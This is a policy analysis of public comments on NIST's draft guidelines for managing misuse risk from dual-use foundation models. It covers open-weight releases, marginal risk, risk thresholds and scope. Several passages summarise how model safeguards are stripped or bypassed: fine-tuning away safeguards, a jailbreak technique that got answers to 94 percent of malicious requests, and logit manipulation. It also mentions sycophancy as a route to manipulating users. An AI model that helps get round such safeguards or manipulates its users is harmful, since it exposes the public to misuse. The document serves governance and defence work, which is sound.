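Developers can try to filter out child sexual abuse images before training, but filters miss some. LAION-5B's developers tried to remove sexually explicit and harmful material from their widely used set of images and captions, but researchers later found real child sexual abuse material in it. A model might also combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults. Preventing that through filtering alone might require removing nearly all sexual images, including legal ones.

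CDT opposed such broad filtering. It supported removing known child abuse images and intimate images that developers know were made or shared without consent. But a filter usually cannot determine from a picture whether an adult consented, and removing all sexual content would also remove medical, educational and artistic material. CDT asked NIST to treat the two kinds of image separately, which makes sense because consent is central for intimate images of adults but irrelevant to child abuse.

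CDT had more success with two narrower requests. NIST added warning messages for people who try to generate abusive images and mentioned StopNCII, a service that uses digital fingerprints to help platforms recognize known intimate images.

### The evidence still needed

NIST's accuracy figures end in 2024. Because detectors do worse on unfamiliar generators, the ones NIST described would probably do worse on content from 2026. Newer detectors may do better, but NIST's figures don't cover them. The proofs about removing watermarks do not go out of date in the same way, but they rest on assumptions about an attacker's computing power and how much quality loss the attacker will accept.

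A convincing test of detectors would use content from generators that the detectors were not trained on, and files that platforms had compressed or resized. It would report the false-positive rate separately for different languages and groups of writers. NIST wanted to know how often people try to remove or forge watermarks, and how often they succeed. Even a weak watermark could be useful if most people who spread fakes never try to do either.

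In October 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute invited outside input on research into synthetic content. Researchers would need data from platforms and AI companies for much of this work, and CDT said this data was getting harder to get. It cited a letter from more than 300 AI researchers, who claimed that companies had suspended the accounts of people studying their systems in good faith and threatened some with legal action. CDT wanted NIST to name the companies and other organizations that should share data, and to ask them to protect users' privacy when they did.

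## Open-weight models and the marginal risk test in the misuse guidelines

People can remove watermarks and other safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see how they use it. This led to one of the main disputes over the misuse guidelines, because NIST wrote the first draft mostly with developers that keep their weights secret in mind.

That draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), has seven objectives for developers:

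1. Anticipate how people could misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
3. Manage the risk of "model theft".
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Manage the risk before releasing the model.
6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after release.
7. Provide appropriate transparency about the risk.

For each objective, NIST suggests practices, ways to carry them out, and documents that could show what a developer did. Developers can use other practices that achieve the same objectives. Comments on the first draft were due on September 9, 2024.

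### Objectives that assume secret weights

Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, pointed out that the objective on model theft assumes the weights are secret, so a developer that publishes its weights would necessarily fail it. Dean W. Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and gave his own views. In 2025 he became a White House adviser on AI and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

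Ball also reviewed the 14 example safeguards at the back of the draft. He counted nine that were fully incompatible with open models and one that seemed to advise against publishing weights at all. The other four applied only to the training stage. His count of nine is a little high, because it appears to include limiting employees' access to the weights and starting with a small audience, and a developer can do both before publishing anything. Most of the rest, such as blocking suspicious users or withdrawing a model, require the developer to keep control of the model.

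Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and offers software for running language models locally, thought the objectives on theft, release and monitoring were "fundamentally misaligned" with open development. For example, a university might publish a model that a volunteer retrains and a company then builds into an app. The university did not decide to release the app and may not know it exists. If the company runs the model on its own computers, the university cannot monitor it. Mozilla added that collecting data from people who run a model locally would probably violate their privacy. It wanted NIST to specify who should carry out each practice.

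The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, objected that developers would have to get involved in the operations of independent businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) feared that companies would lose access to the best open models. NIST had told developers to release a model only when they were adequately managing its misuse risk. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a technology policy think tank, Jung (2024) called the practices on release "flatly hostile" to open models and thought NIST's advice ignored the benefits of release.

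The draft gave developers more leeway than these comments suggest. NIST asked them to prevent theft only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", and to monitor use "where possible". Jung wrote that only a footnote mentioned weighing benefits, but NIST also told developers to weigh them when deciding how much risk to accept. But the critics were right that NIST gave developers of open-weight models little practical help. It advised them to consider other ways of spotting misuse when the weights were widely available, but did not name any.

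### Why released weights are hard to control

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued for treating open-weight models more cautiously. The five researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI but again gave their own views. They pointed out that people can remove an open model's safeguards, that the developer cannot take the model back, and that nobody can keep it from particular users, such as terrorists or authoritarian governments.

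Suppose that a month after release, someone discovers how to get a model to help with making a virus. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can start blocking those requests the same day. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the old one can keep it.

Schuett and colleagues also recognized that open models help researchers, allow outside oversight and spread control of AI more widely. They wanted developers to consider alternatives to publishing the weights, to assess the risks of a highly capable model more thoroughly before publishing it, and to keep the weights private if a model was more capable than every existing one.

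Mozilla and the AI Alliance argued that openness makes models safer because more people can look for flaws. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of testing. According to Ball, on the same day as the draft, NIST released a testing tool that worked only on open models. But outsiders who find a dangerous flaw cannot make everyone who has downloaded the model install a fix, so their discovery may do more to make the next model safe than the current one.

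Ball also argued that nobody could point to a major security incident that would not have happened without open models. The lack of a known incident was reasonable evidence about the models of 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about stronger ones. Evidence of such an incident would also be hard to find, because a model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with its developer.

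### How the marginal risk test works

In a comment submitted by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024), four researchers said decisions about releasing a model should focus on its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. For biological weapons, they suggested comparing what a model provides with what people can find through search engines and Wikipedia.

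Suppose testers give novices a difficult but harmless laboratory task, with these results:

| What the novices use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| A search engine | 10 percent |
| The new model on its developer's servers, with safeguards | 12 percent |
| The best existing open-weight model, without safeguards | 18 percent |
| The new model with published weights, without safeguards | 20 percent |

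Publishing the new model's weights adds ten percentage points compared with the search engine, but only two compared with the existing open model. An attacker can already download the existing model, so two points is the better estimate of what this release would add.

If no comparable open model existed, the attacker's best alternative would be the new model with its safeguards, at 12 percent. Publishing the weights would then add eight points. The first developer to publish a model with a given ability can therefore add much more risk than those that follow. This supports the caution that Schuett and colleagues wanted for the most capable models. But their rule would allow a developer to publish a model that only equals the best closed one, and that model could still be the first of its ability that people can run without safeguards.

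Small additions can also accumulate. Starting from the search engine's 10 percent, five releases that each added two percentage points would double the success rate, although no single release would look dangerous. Comparing every new model with a search engine as well as with its predecessor would reveal the total. A small increase in probability can also be a large increase in risk if the potential harm is severe. Two percentage points matter far more for a step toward a pandemic than for a step toward a phishing email.

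Princeton CITP added that attackers might gain as much by giving an existing model more computing time or task-specific tools as by switching to a newer model. A fair comparison would therefore give both models the same computing time and tools.

The AI Alliance, Mozilla, Jung and the Chamber wanted NIST to use marginal risk. So did Abbate and Lekas of SIIA, who thought it could separate the risks of widely open models from those of more controlled ones. The AI Alliance, Jung and the Chamber cited a report on open models in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, had used this standard.

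NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024, four days after NIST released the draft, so NIST could hardly have cited it. The draft already included a version of the test without using the term. In Practice 1.2, NIST told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other models and digital tools.

### What NIST changed

NIST announced that it had revised the guidelines so that developers of open models could apply them proportionately. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), revises many of the passages that the critics disliked.

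| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Third objective | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
| Scope | Misuse risk in general | The "additional or novel" misuse risk that a model introduces |
| Comparison with existing tools | In Practice 1.2, without the term "marginal risk" | In Practice 1.3, with the term |
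| Publishing weights | "Ensure the level of access to the model's weights is appropriate" | "Release the model in stages" |
| Ways of distributing a model | No mention of open-source repositories | Open-source repositories included |
| Misuse of published weights | Consider other ways of monitoring | Maintain a way to learn of misuse, and work with the platforms that host the model |

Adding "if necessary" to the third objective's name makes it fit open models better, since weights that a developer has released publicly can't be stolen. But the change mostly moved a condition from the objective's description into its heading.

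The changes on marginal risk were more substantial. NIST now tells developers to work out what attackers can already do with existing models and other digital tools, then assess what the new model adds. Developers should also consider whether a model makes attacks cheaper, more frequent or more effective, so a model can add risk without making any new kind of attack possible. In its appendix on chemical and biological weapons, NIST notes that how much a model adds depends on the attacker. Someone who can already make a known pathogen in a professional laboratory would gain less from a model.

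NIST did not explain which baseline to use when a search engine and an existing model give very different answers, as in the example above. It also left marginal risk out of the glossary, though Mozilla had wanted it included. The glossary still defines misuse risk as the probability and magnitude of harm from deliberate misuse, with no comparison to other tools.

"Release the model in stages" is a practical option for open developers, who can first offer a model through their own servers, observe its effects, and publish the weights later. NIST kept its warning that developers have very few ways to limit a model's spread once the weights are widely available. Staged release suits a company with plenty of servers, but a volunteer project may not be able to afford hosting a large model. Mozilla had also pointed out that the weights of some open models may be public throughout development,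 which leaves no private stage.

One change went against the critics. In a footnote to the first draft, NIST asked developers to weigh limits on access to the weights against the benefits of access for innovation and research. Jung had dismissed this footnote as too little. NIST left it out of the second draft's list of safeguards, although it still told developers to consider the costs and benefits of their planned safeguards.

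### Which requests NIST met

The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. A comparison with the second draft mostly supports this.

| AI Alliance request | Result |
|---|---|
| Use marginal risk | Met |
| Cover everyone involved, not just the original developers | Mostly met: NIST added advice for eight other groups but kept its focus on developers |
| Require confidentiality only where a model depends on it | Mostly met |
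| Provide a framework for measuring misuse risk | Met, with a new appendix on types of tests |
| Recommend ways for people to report harmful outputs | Partly met, through feedback on misuse |
| Recommend bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws | Already in the first draft |
| Recommend research instead of practices that depend on undeveloped methods | Mostly not met: NIST acknowledged that the methods were immature but kept the practices |
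| Describe the benefits of open models | Not met |

Several other commenters also asked for a marginal risk test and for more attention to companies that build on a model, so the AI Alliance's comment may not have caused the changes.

Other commenters had less success with their more specific requests. Jung wanted separate guidelines for open and closed models, or at least for NIST to indicate clearly which practices applied to each. NIST kept one document and did not sort the practices by model type. The Chamber asked for a crosswalk, or point-by-point comparison, between the guidelines and NTIA's report. NIST cited the report in its discussion of scope but did not provide the comparison.

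Mozilla wanted NIST to define "gradients of access", a scale from a chat window to a full download, with the risks at each step. This would have helped developers choose among stages in a staged release. NIST did not adopt the scale, but in both drafts it advised red teams to consider each level of access an attacker might have.

Mozilla also suggested defining misuse as a violation of the model's license or terms of service. NIST was right not to do this. Under that definition, if a developer published a model under a license that forbids nothing, even building a weapon with it would not count as misuse.

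Ball asked for advice on making safeguards harder to remove through fine-tuning. NIST's first draft already had a line on this, which NIST kept without explaining how well such methods work. NIST also did not adopt the recommendation from Schuett and colleagues to keep a model's weights private when it is more capable than all existing models.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI researchers ran something close to a marginal risk test before the company released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks. The fine-tuned models performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model. They may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but they were not a large advance. This is useful evidence about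 one release, but it comes from the company that wanted to release the models.

CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation in September 2025 of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models in the comparison. These figures do not measure marginal risk, because a response may be no more useful to an attacker than a web page. An open-weight model's refusals also offer little protection against a determined attacker.

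Open models could also add to the risk of cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2025 that AI would make attacks more frequent and more effective.

Under NIST's second draft, more frequent or cheaper attacks count as added risk even if the methods are old. But a general warning about AI does not show how much of the risk would come from open models, since attackers might misuse closed ones instead.

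A large randomized trial could measure a model's marginal risk more directly. Researchers would divide novices among the four conditions in the table above and have them attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. For such trials, NIST recommends matching the participants' expertise and time to those of likely attackers. It also recommends examining the best performers, because a few of them could pose a serious risk even if the average improvement is small.

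The main obstacle is the number of participants. To detect the difference between 10 and 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect). To detect the difference between 18 and 20 percent, they would need about 6,000. Researchers could therefore test fairly easily whether a model is more dangerous than a search engine, but would find it hard to test whether it is slightly more dangerous than the last open model.

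Investigators could learn more from real cyberattacks, but they would need to record which model the attacker used, whether the attacker had removed its safeguards, and whether an older or closed model could have done the same work.

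## Whether developers should set risk limits and halt when they are exceeded

After estimating how much risk its model adds, a developer still has to decide how much is too much. In the first draft of the misuse guidelines, NIST told developers to decide this in advance for each threat, and to release a model only if its risk stayed within the limit. Commenters disagreed about whether anyone could measure risk well enough to apply such limits. In the second draft, NIST dropped the instruction to set limits but kept some advice that makes sense only if developers have them.

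### How the first draft's limits worked

In the first draft, NIST told developers to start with a "threat profile", a description of who might attack, what they would try to do, and which of the model's abilities would help them. For example, a company planning a chatbot more capable than its current one might worry that a small group without laboratory training could use it to make a pathogen.

The company then estimates the impact by considering whether the model would make an attack cheaper, larger or more effective than existing tools allow, how often people might try, and whether something else would stop them, such as a supplier refusing to sell them materials. It also forecasts the new model's abilities by comparing it with similar models that have already been tested.

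Under Practice 2.1, the company sets a limit for this threat. NIST gave no numbers, but the company might, for example, accept at most 10 chances in 100,000 per year that the model will lead to a deadly attack. It should weigh benefits when choosing the limit, so it could accept more risk from a model that speeds up vaccine research than from one that writes advertisements.

Practice 3.2 applies before development. The company estimates that if someone stole the model, the yearly chance of an attack would be 100 in 100,000. If the chance of theft is 20 percent, the risk from theft is 20 in 100,000, or twice the company's limit. NIST told developers in this position to adjust or halt development until the risk was within their limits. Better security might cut the chance of theft to 5 percent and the risk to 5 in 100,000.

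Once the model is built, the company tests it and adds the risk from releasing it to its assessment. Under Practice 5.3, the company should release the model only if the risk is adequately managed. Otherwise, it should decide whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

| Stage (risks per 100,000 per year) | Theft | Release | Total | Decision, with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development, current security | 20 | | 20 | Adjust or halt |
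| Before development, better security | 5 | | 5 | Develop |
| After testing, release to everyone | 5 | 8 | 13 | Modify, delay or cancel |
| After testing, release to vetted customers | 5 | 3 | 8 | Release, if the margin is wide enough |

NIST also suggested the margin in the last row. It advised developers to consider staying some distance below their limit, especially for severe or uncertain risks, because attackers keep finding new ways to use a model and get around its safeguards.

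The instruction to halt in Practice 3.2 concerned only theft, so a company with excellent security could still build a model that was too dangerous to release. NIST went further only in the last entry of its list of example safeguards, where it acknowledged that a developer might have to abandon a model if nothing else could protect it from misuse.

NIST also told developers to keep refining their limits, for example when they expected greater benefits. That is reasonable if the benefits are real, but it lets a company raise its limit just as a profitable model approaches it.

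### Arguments for stricter or better limits

MIRI (2024) did not want developers to have sole control over their risk limits. At a minimum, independent experts and the public should be able to criticize the limits, and ideally qualified outsiders would set or approve them. MIRI also wanted the limits to be numerical, such as a promise not to deploy a model in any way that creates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people.

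That example covers a single deployment. If developers made 100 independent deployments, each at the limit, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 9.5 percent. The limit for a single model may therefore need to be far lower than the risk people would accept from all models together.

MIRI conceded that no good method existed for telling when a developer had crossed a limit like this. For the most severe risks, it wanted developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and to have independent assessors check it. It also wanted "red lines", firm commitments to halt development or restrict deployment if a model shows certain abilities in specific tests.

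Schuett and colleagues thought NIST's advice on limits was broadly appropriate but opposed basing release decisions on risk estimates, because the estimates were too unreliable. They preferred to use a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model's developer needs stronger safeguards. The company in the example might commit to adding safeguards before release if more than 15 percent of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with the chatbot's help. Testers can observe that percentage directly, unlike the yearly chance of an attack.

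Someone still has to choose the 15 percent. Schuett and colleagues suggested deriving it from the risk limit, by working out what level of ability would make an attack unacceptably likely. The company would still rely on an unreliable estimate, but it would make that estimate early, when it has less reason to want a particular answer than it will the week before a launch.

Like Microsoft, they warned that a model might have memorized a test's answers, and that it might have a dangerous ability that users fail to draw out or benefit from. They wanted developers to check test results against other evidence, including monitoring after release and studies of how much a model helps people.

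They listed four possible starting points for setting limits: limits from other industries, a comparison of harms and benefits, surveys, and the risks people already accept. These could produce quite different limits, and there was no best practice for choosing among them. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) also called for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues wanted safety cases only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the executive order's general reporting threshold. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 self-supervised models with tens of billions of parameters, and that few if any posed serious risks. Writing a safety case for each would have been a lot of work for little benefit.

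### Objections to limits

SIIA (2024) thought the methods for understanding and reducing misuse risk were "in their infancy", which made it hard for a company to work out how much risk it could tolerate. It wanted NIST to provide technical guidance for every practice or, where none existed, to label the practice "aspirational" and say when guidance might follow.

Such a label would help a company see what it could do now and what still needed research. In the first draft, NIST called each of its seven objectives "an aspirational outcome" but did not say which individual practices were aspirational. But a company might treat "aspirational" as permission to ignore a whole practice, even the parts it could manage.

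SIIA singled out the objective on managing risk before release as "extremely difficult" for any developer. It expected people to take "managing risk" to mean eliminating any chance of harm, although NIST had told developers to choose an acceptable level of risk and weigh benefits against it. SIIA was also thinking of lawmakers, who had begun to build NIST's guidance into laws such as Colorado's AI act. If a state required companies to stay within a risk limit, they would have to prove their compliance with methods that NIST itself described as nascent.

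The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that applies economics to legal questions, argued that many of AI's risks were still "largely hypothetical" and that policymakers should not concentrate on them without giving enough weight to AI's benefits. It preferred rules based on observed harms or, failing that, on marginal risk. It did not specifically discuss risk thresholds or halting, but its objections apply to both.

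ICLE's complaint about benefits was only partly fair, because NIST had told developers to weigh benefits when setting limits, though it had not explained how. A company would have to compare, for example, faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic, and both are harder for it to predict than its own revenue.

ICLE also thought that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA might be able to stop an attack by checking its orders, for much less than it would cost an AI developer to withhold a model. This is a good reason for a developer to count other people's precautions when it estimates risk, as NIST recommended, but a weaker reason to have no limit, because the developer may find those precautions inadequate.

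Waiting for observed harm, like relying on complaints and appeals, can mean acting too late, because the first engineered pandemic could be the disaster the limit was meant to prevent.

The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit, took no position on risk limits or on halting development. It welcomed NIST's admission that misuse was hard to measure and said that best practices should change as the science matured. The forum based its comment partly on areas of consensus, so its silence may mean that its member firms had not agreed on limits.

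The forum also asked NIST to distinguish a model from the system that a company builds around it, which may include extra safeguards, and to recognize the value of testing both. The chatbot in the example might exceed a limit on its own but stay within it with a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. A limit is therefore ambiguous unless the company specifies whether it applies to the model or the system.

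MIRI and SIIA largely agreed about how poor the measurements were, but MIRI thought a developer unsure of a model's abilities should be slower to release it, while SIIA wanted NIST to ask only for what was technically feasible. MIRI's position is stronger for releases that cannot be undone, such as publishing a powerful model's weights. If a developer can withdraw a model quickly, it can rely on a rougher estimate, and MIRI recommended reversible deployment for powerful models.

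### What NIST changed

NIST rewrote most of the passages about limits in the second draft.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations" |
| Halting development | Halt until the risk of theft is within the company's limits | Halt on learning of an increased risk of unauthorized access, until it is "adequately managed" |
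| Release when risk is too high | "Modified, delayed, or canceled" | "Modified or delayed" |
| Margin of safety | Between the estimated risk and the company's tolerance | Between the estimated risk and the likely real-world risk |
| Withdrawing a released model | If it displays "significant misuse risk" | If it displays "sufficiently extreme misuse risk" |
| Last resort | Change the plan, "or else not develop the model at all" | Change the plan, including by "delaying the development of the model" |

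The change to Practice 2.1 matters most. Under the new version, the company in the example identifies the safeguards its chatbot's abilities require, such as a filter and a monitoring system, and explains why they are adequate, but it does not have to decide how much risk would be too much. NIST also removed the company's thresholds from the list of documents the company might share, so outsiders would have no earlier commitment to compare with the test results.

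The new practice somewhat resembles the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues wanted, since both match safeguards to a model's capabilities. But NIST did not include a fixed cutoff, whereas Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to set thresholds in advance and deploy a model only if it stayed below them or had adequate safeguards.

Dropping "canceled" makes less difference in theory, because a delay can last forever, but it could matter more inside a company. An employee who thought a release should be abandoned could have cited the first draft, which treated cancellation as an ordinary outcome of a risk assessment. Under the second draft, that employee could ask only for changes or more time.

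The last-resort entry is now inconsistent. NIST kept a heading that tells developers to stop developing a model that presents significant misuse risk, but the text beneath it calls for a delay at most. Companies could follow either one, depending on how cautious they are.

The explicit recommendation to halt development remained in Practice 3.2, which is about security. NIST still told developers not to build a model that depends on secrecy until they had sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access. But the company in the example would no longer compare its 20 in 100,000 with a limit. It would halt if it learned that the risk of unauthorized access had grown, for instance because hackers had broken into its network. Discovering that the chatbot was unexpectedly good at biology would not trigger this recommendation unless it also made such access more likely.

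The new margin of safety can make a risk estimate more cautious, but it does not help a company decide whether to proceed. Suppose a company estimates a risk of 8 in 100,000 and adds 4 because real attackers may have more time than its testers. Under the first draft, the company would hold back because the total of 12 exceeds its limit of 10. Under the second, it may have no limit to compare the 12 with.

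NIST kept some limits in the second draft, which told developers to consider their "risk tolerances" when planning safeguards and to document that a deployment's risks were within those tolerances. A company that follows this advice has to choose a tolerance at some point, but NIST no longer told it to do so before testing the model.

SIIA got much of what it wanted, but not the label it had asked for. NIST added a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may be unachievable given the state of the science, and that the practices may then serve mainly as steps toward them. NIST did not say whose comments had led to the footnote or to the changes on limits.

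In its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy praised the first draft's risk thresholds as a sign that NIST was using recent research. Six months later, its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before measuring the risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) similarly asked NIST to link safeguards to levels of risk or harm in the appendix on chemical and biological weapons.

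### Limits in companies' own frameworks

Some developers had adopted limits without waiting for NIST. According to Schuett and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks by September 2024, and another 13 developers had signaled that they would do so by February 2025. Those 13 had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from a summit in Seoul. The commitments define a threshold as the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

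That definition allows a company to continue after it reaches a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. Schuett and colleagues described the same approach in the frameworks companies were already using. By contrast, they define a red line as a limit that applies regardless of the developer's safeguards.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how such a limit can work. The fine-tuned models did worse than o3, which was below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could compare the models with its limit without estimating the probability of an attack. But it wrote the limit, ran the tests and made the decision itself, the arrangement MIRI objected to.

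NIST's second draft suggested that developers align their public reports on misuse with existing commitments, including the ones from Seoul. This may also lead some companies to publish the kind of threshold that NIST had removed from Practice 2.1.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Counting disasters would be a very slow way to test whether risk limits work. Developers would need about 3,000 comparable deployments in a row without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one was below MIRI's figure of 1 in 1,000. By then, the models would have changed so much that the early deployments would reveal little about the latest ones.

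Forecasts are easier to check. MIRI wanted developers to record their predictions about models' abilities and how accurate these turned out to be. In the second draft, NIST similarly suggested comparing past risk assessments with the real effects of models already in use. A limit applied before development would offer little protection if forecasts often missed dangerous abilities, but SIIA's objection would be much weaker if they were usually close.

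Researchers could also ask several independent teams to assess whether the same model exceeds the same limit. A limit is of little use if half the teams conclude that the model exceeds it and half disagree. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not. Near misses should be more common than disasters, so reports of them could show sooner whether models judged to be within a limit were safe.

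None of these tests would show whether companies obey their limits. To check this, outsiders would need to know what the limit was before testing, and they would need the test results and a record of what the company did next. The most informative cases would be when a model exceeded the limit shortly before a planned release, because the company would then have had to delay the release, strengthen the model's safeguards or change the limit.

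## Which harms, companies and tests the misuse guidelines cover

In the misuse guidelines, NIST told developers to look for deliberate harm, and it wrote mainly for the companies that first build a model. Several commenters thought the guidelines left out too many harms and companies. Others wanted more detail on how outsiders could check a developer's tests.

### Bias, hallucination and privacy

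In the first draft, NIST covered weapons development, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It explicitly excluded "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" (the last is also called confabulation) and pointed readers to the AI RMF and the generative AI profile for advice on them.

NIST's misuse guidelines apply to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, though NIST noted that people can also misuse smaller ones, such as some image generators. A company could therefore sell a small image generator that makes abusive images and not be covered by the guidelines, even though they list those images as a harm.

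In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), two EPIC lawyers argued that the guidelines should cover bias because attackers can exploit or introduce it. For example, someone might deliberately bias a model that financial firms use, changing how businesses and consumers trade in ways that destabilize markets. Bias can also distort a developer's own tests and hide a misuse risk.

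EPIC used "bias" for several different problems. The attack on financial firms is sabotage, and NIST had already covered the poisoning of training data in its secure development practices. But a hiring program that favors men because of its training data isn't misuse, since nobody intends the harm, and EPIC's examples give little reason to treat it as misuse.

In their joint comment, CDT and Data & Society made a better argument, that people can discriminate on purpose. They cited researchers who altered the probabilities a model uses to choose its next token. The model then responded to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups. A landlord could also use a chatbot to write advertisements that put off certain tenants. Both examples fit NIST's definition of misuse risk. NIST could still reply that most such cases are not serious threats to public safety, which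 is the executive order's standard.

CDT and Data & Society also argued that developers cannot manage the harms on NIST's list without considering bias. Faked intimate images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. Automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. If tools for detecting faked images worked as badly on images of LGBTQ+ people, some of the most likely victims would get the least protection. The two groups said leaving out these kinds of misuse would be a "significant failure", and feared developers would care less about misuse that mostly hurts marginalized people.

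EPIC's other complaint was about privacy. Developers cannot easily delete the personal details that a model has memorized from its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone works out from a model's output whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's files, this could reveal that a person was a patient there. In an attribute inference attack, someone who already knows harmless facts about a person uses the model to infer a sensitive one.

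Developers can make these attacks harder by adding random noise, a technique called differential privacy. EPIC noted that no single place to add it solves the whole problem. Noise in the training data works better against attribute inference than against membership inference, while noise in the calculations that guide training works better against membership inference. Noise in the finished weights may hinder both attacks, but it makes the model much less accurate. EPIC wanted NIST to discuss privacy under all seven objectives, though its five examples covered only the first four.

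In the second draft, NIST stopped naming the harms it excluded and wrote only that the document "does not address all important risks from foundation models". It dropped deception from its opening examples of misuse, added no practice on bias, and kept its warning that some safeguards may reduce users' privacy. The new wording is less likely to suggest that discrimination is unimportant, but a developer would do much the same work under either draft.

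NIST was inconsistent about whether the guidelines cover accidents. It excluded accidental harm to public safety in a footnote to the second draft, but suggested in the appendix on chemical and biological weapons that organizations also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise.

### Companies other than the first developer

NIST acknowledged in the first draft that deployers, evaluators, civil society groups and government agencies help manage misuse, but said they were "not the focus". SIIA thought NIST paid too little attention to the rest of the value chain.

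CDT and Data & Society argued that the guidelines should cover deployers because deployers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Companies often fine-tune a model for their own product, and researchers have found that even harmless training examples can erode its safeguards. Some common ways of writing prompts can do this too. If a software company fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of questions about tax deductions, the chatbot may also become more willing to help someone break into a bank's network. The original developer's tests would not reveal this, because the developer ran them on the unmodified model.

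Those tests may also measure the wrong thing for a particular product. CDT and Data & Society gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy may be a reasonable sign that a chatbot could manipulate people's political decisions, but it matters little in an app that sets reminders. The two groups wanted NIST to advise developers on explaining these limits to deployers and to list testing tools for deployers among its example safeguards. Meta and Google had already released such tools with their open models.

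Princeton CITP thought many of the best defenses would come from companies at the "attack surface", the place where an attacker uses what a model has produced. This is usually a social media platform in the case of disinformation, and may be the software that runs critical infrastructure in the case of hacking. A developer could give that software's maintainers early access to a new model so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It could also let platforms use a watermark detector that it withholds from the public, to help them spot automated accounts. Princeton CITP admitted that more sophisticated attackers could use open-weight models instead.

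Stanford HAI (2024), a comment from researchers working with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, asked NIST to write similar guidance for the rest of the supply chain. NIST added a section with advice for eight groups to the second draft, but it did not write separate guidelines.

| Group | What NIST suggested |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies and other compute providers | Protect model weights, and match the level of security to the misuse risk |
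| Platforms that host models | Adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and monitor for violations |
| Companies that adapt or deploy models | Start from the developer's information, then manage the risks of their own product |
| App stores and other distribution platforms | Set terms of service, apply safeguards, and report misuse |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Help define standards and develop reliable audits |
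| Academics and other researchers | Develop safeguards and better ways to measure risk |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, and enforce the law |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models |

Each group gets about a paragraph, mostly on what it "can" do. For details, NIST refers most groups to the objectives it wrote for developers. It tells companies that deploy models to review all seven objectives "if necessary", so a hospital or a bank would still have to work out which parts apply to it. The advice to the public is more practical because, in the second draft, NIST also told developers to have a process for handling concerns from the public. In the first draft, that process covered only concerns from employees and contractors.

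NIST partly adopted Princeton CITP's idea by adding a category of safeguards in which developers work with others on defenses outside the model, such as fixing software flaws, filtering out AI-enabled fraud, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It did less about accidental damage to safeguards. NIST acknowledged that safeguards are often "brittle", but it did not include in its seven objectives any advice that developers warn deployers that harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

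### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Stanford HAI distinguished between repeating a developer's tests and running new ones. Outsiders can find mistakes in a test by repeating it, but by designing their own they can also examine questions the developer did not. For example, a developer might accurately report that its model cannot design a new virus but never have tested whether the model can help someone grow a known one.

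Only three of 14 major developers tested for intentional harm in a way that outsiders could reproduce, according to a May 2024 index that Stanford HAI cited. In one study, changing only the format of a prompt, a seemingly minor detail, altered a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

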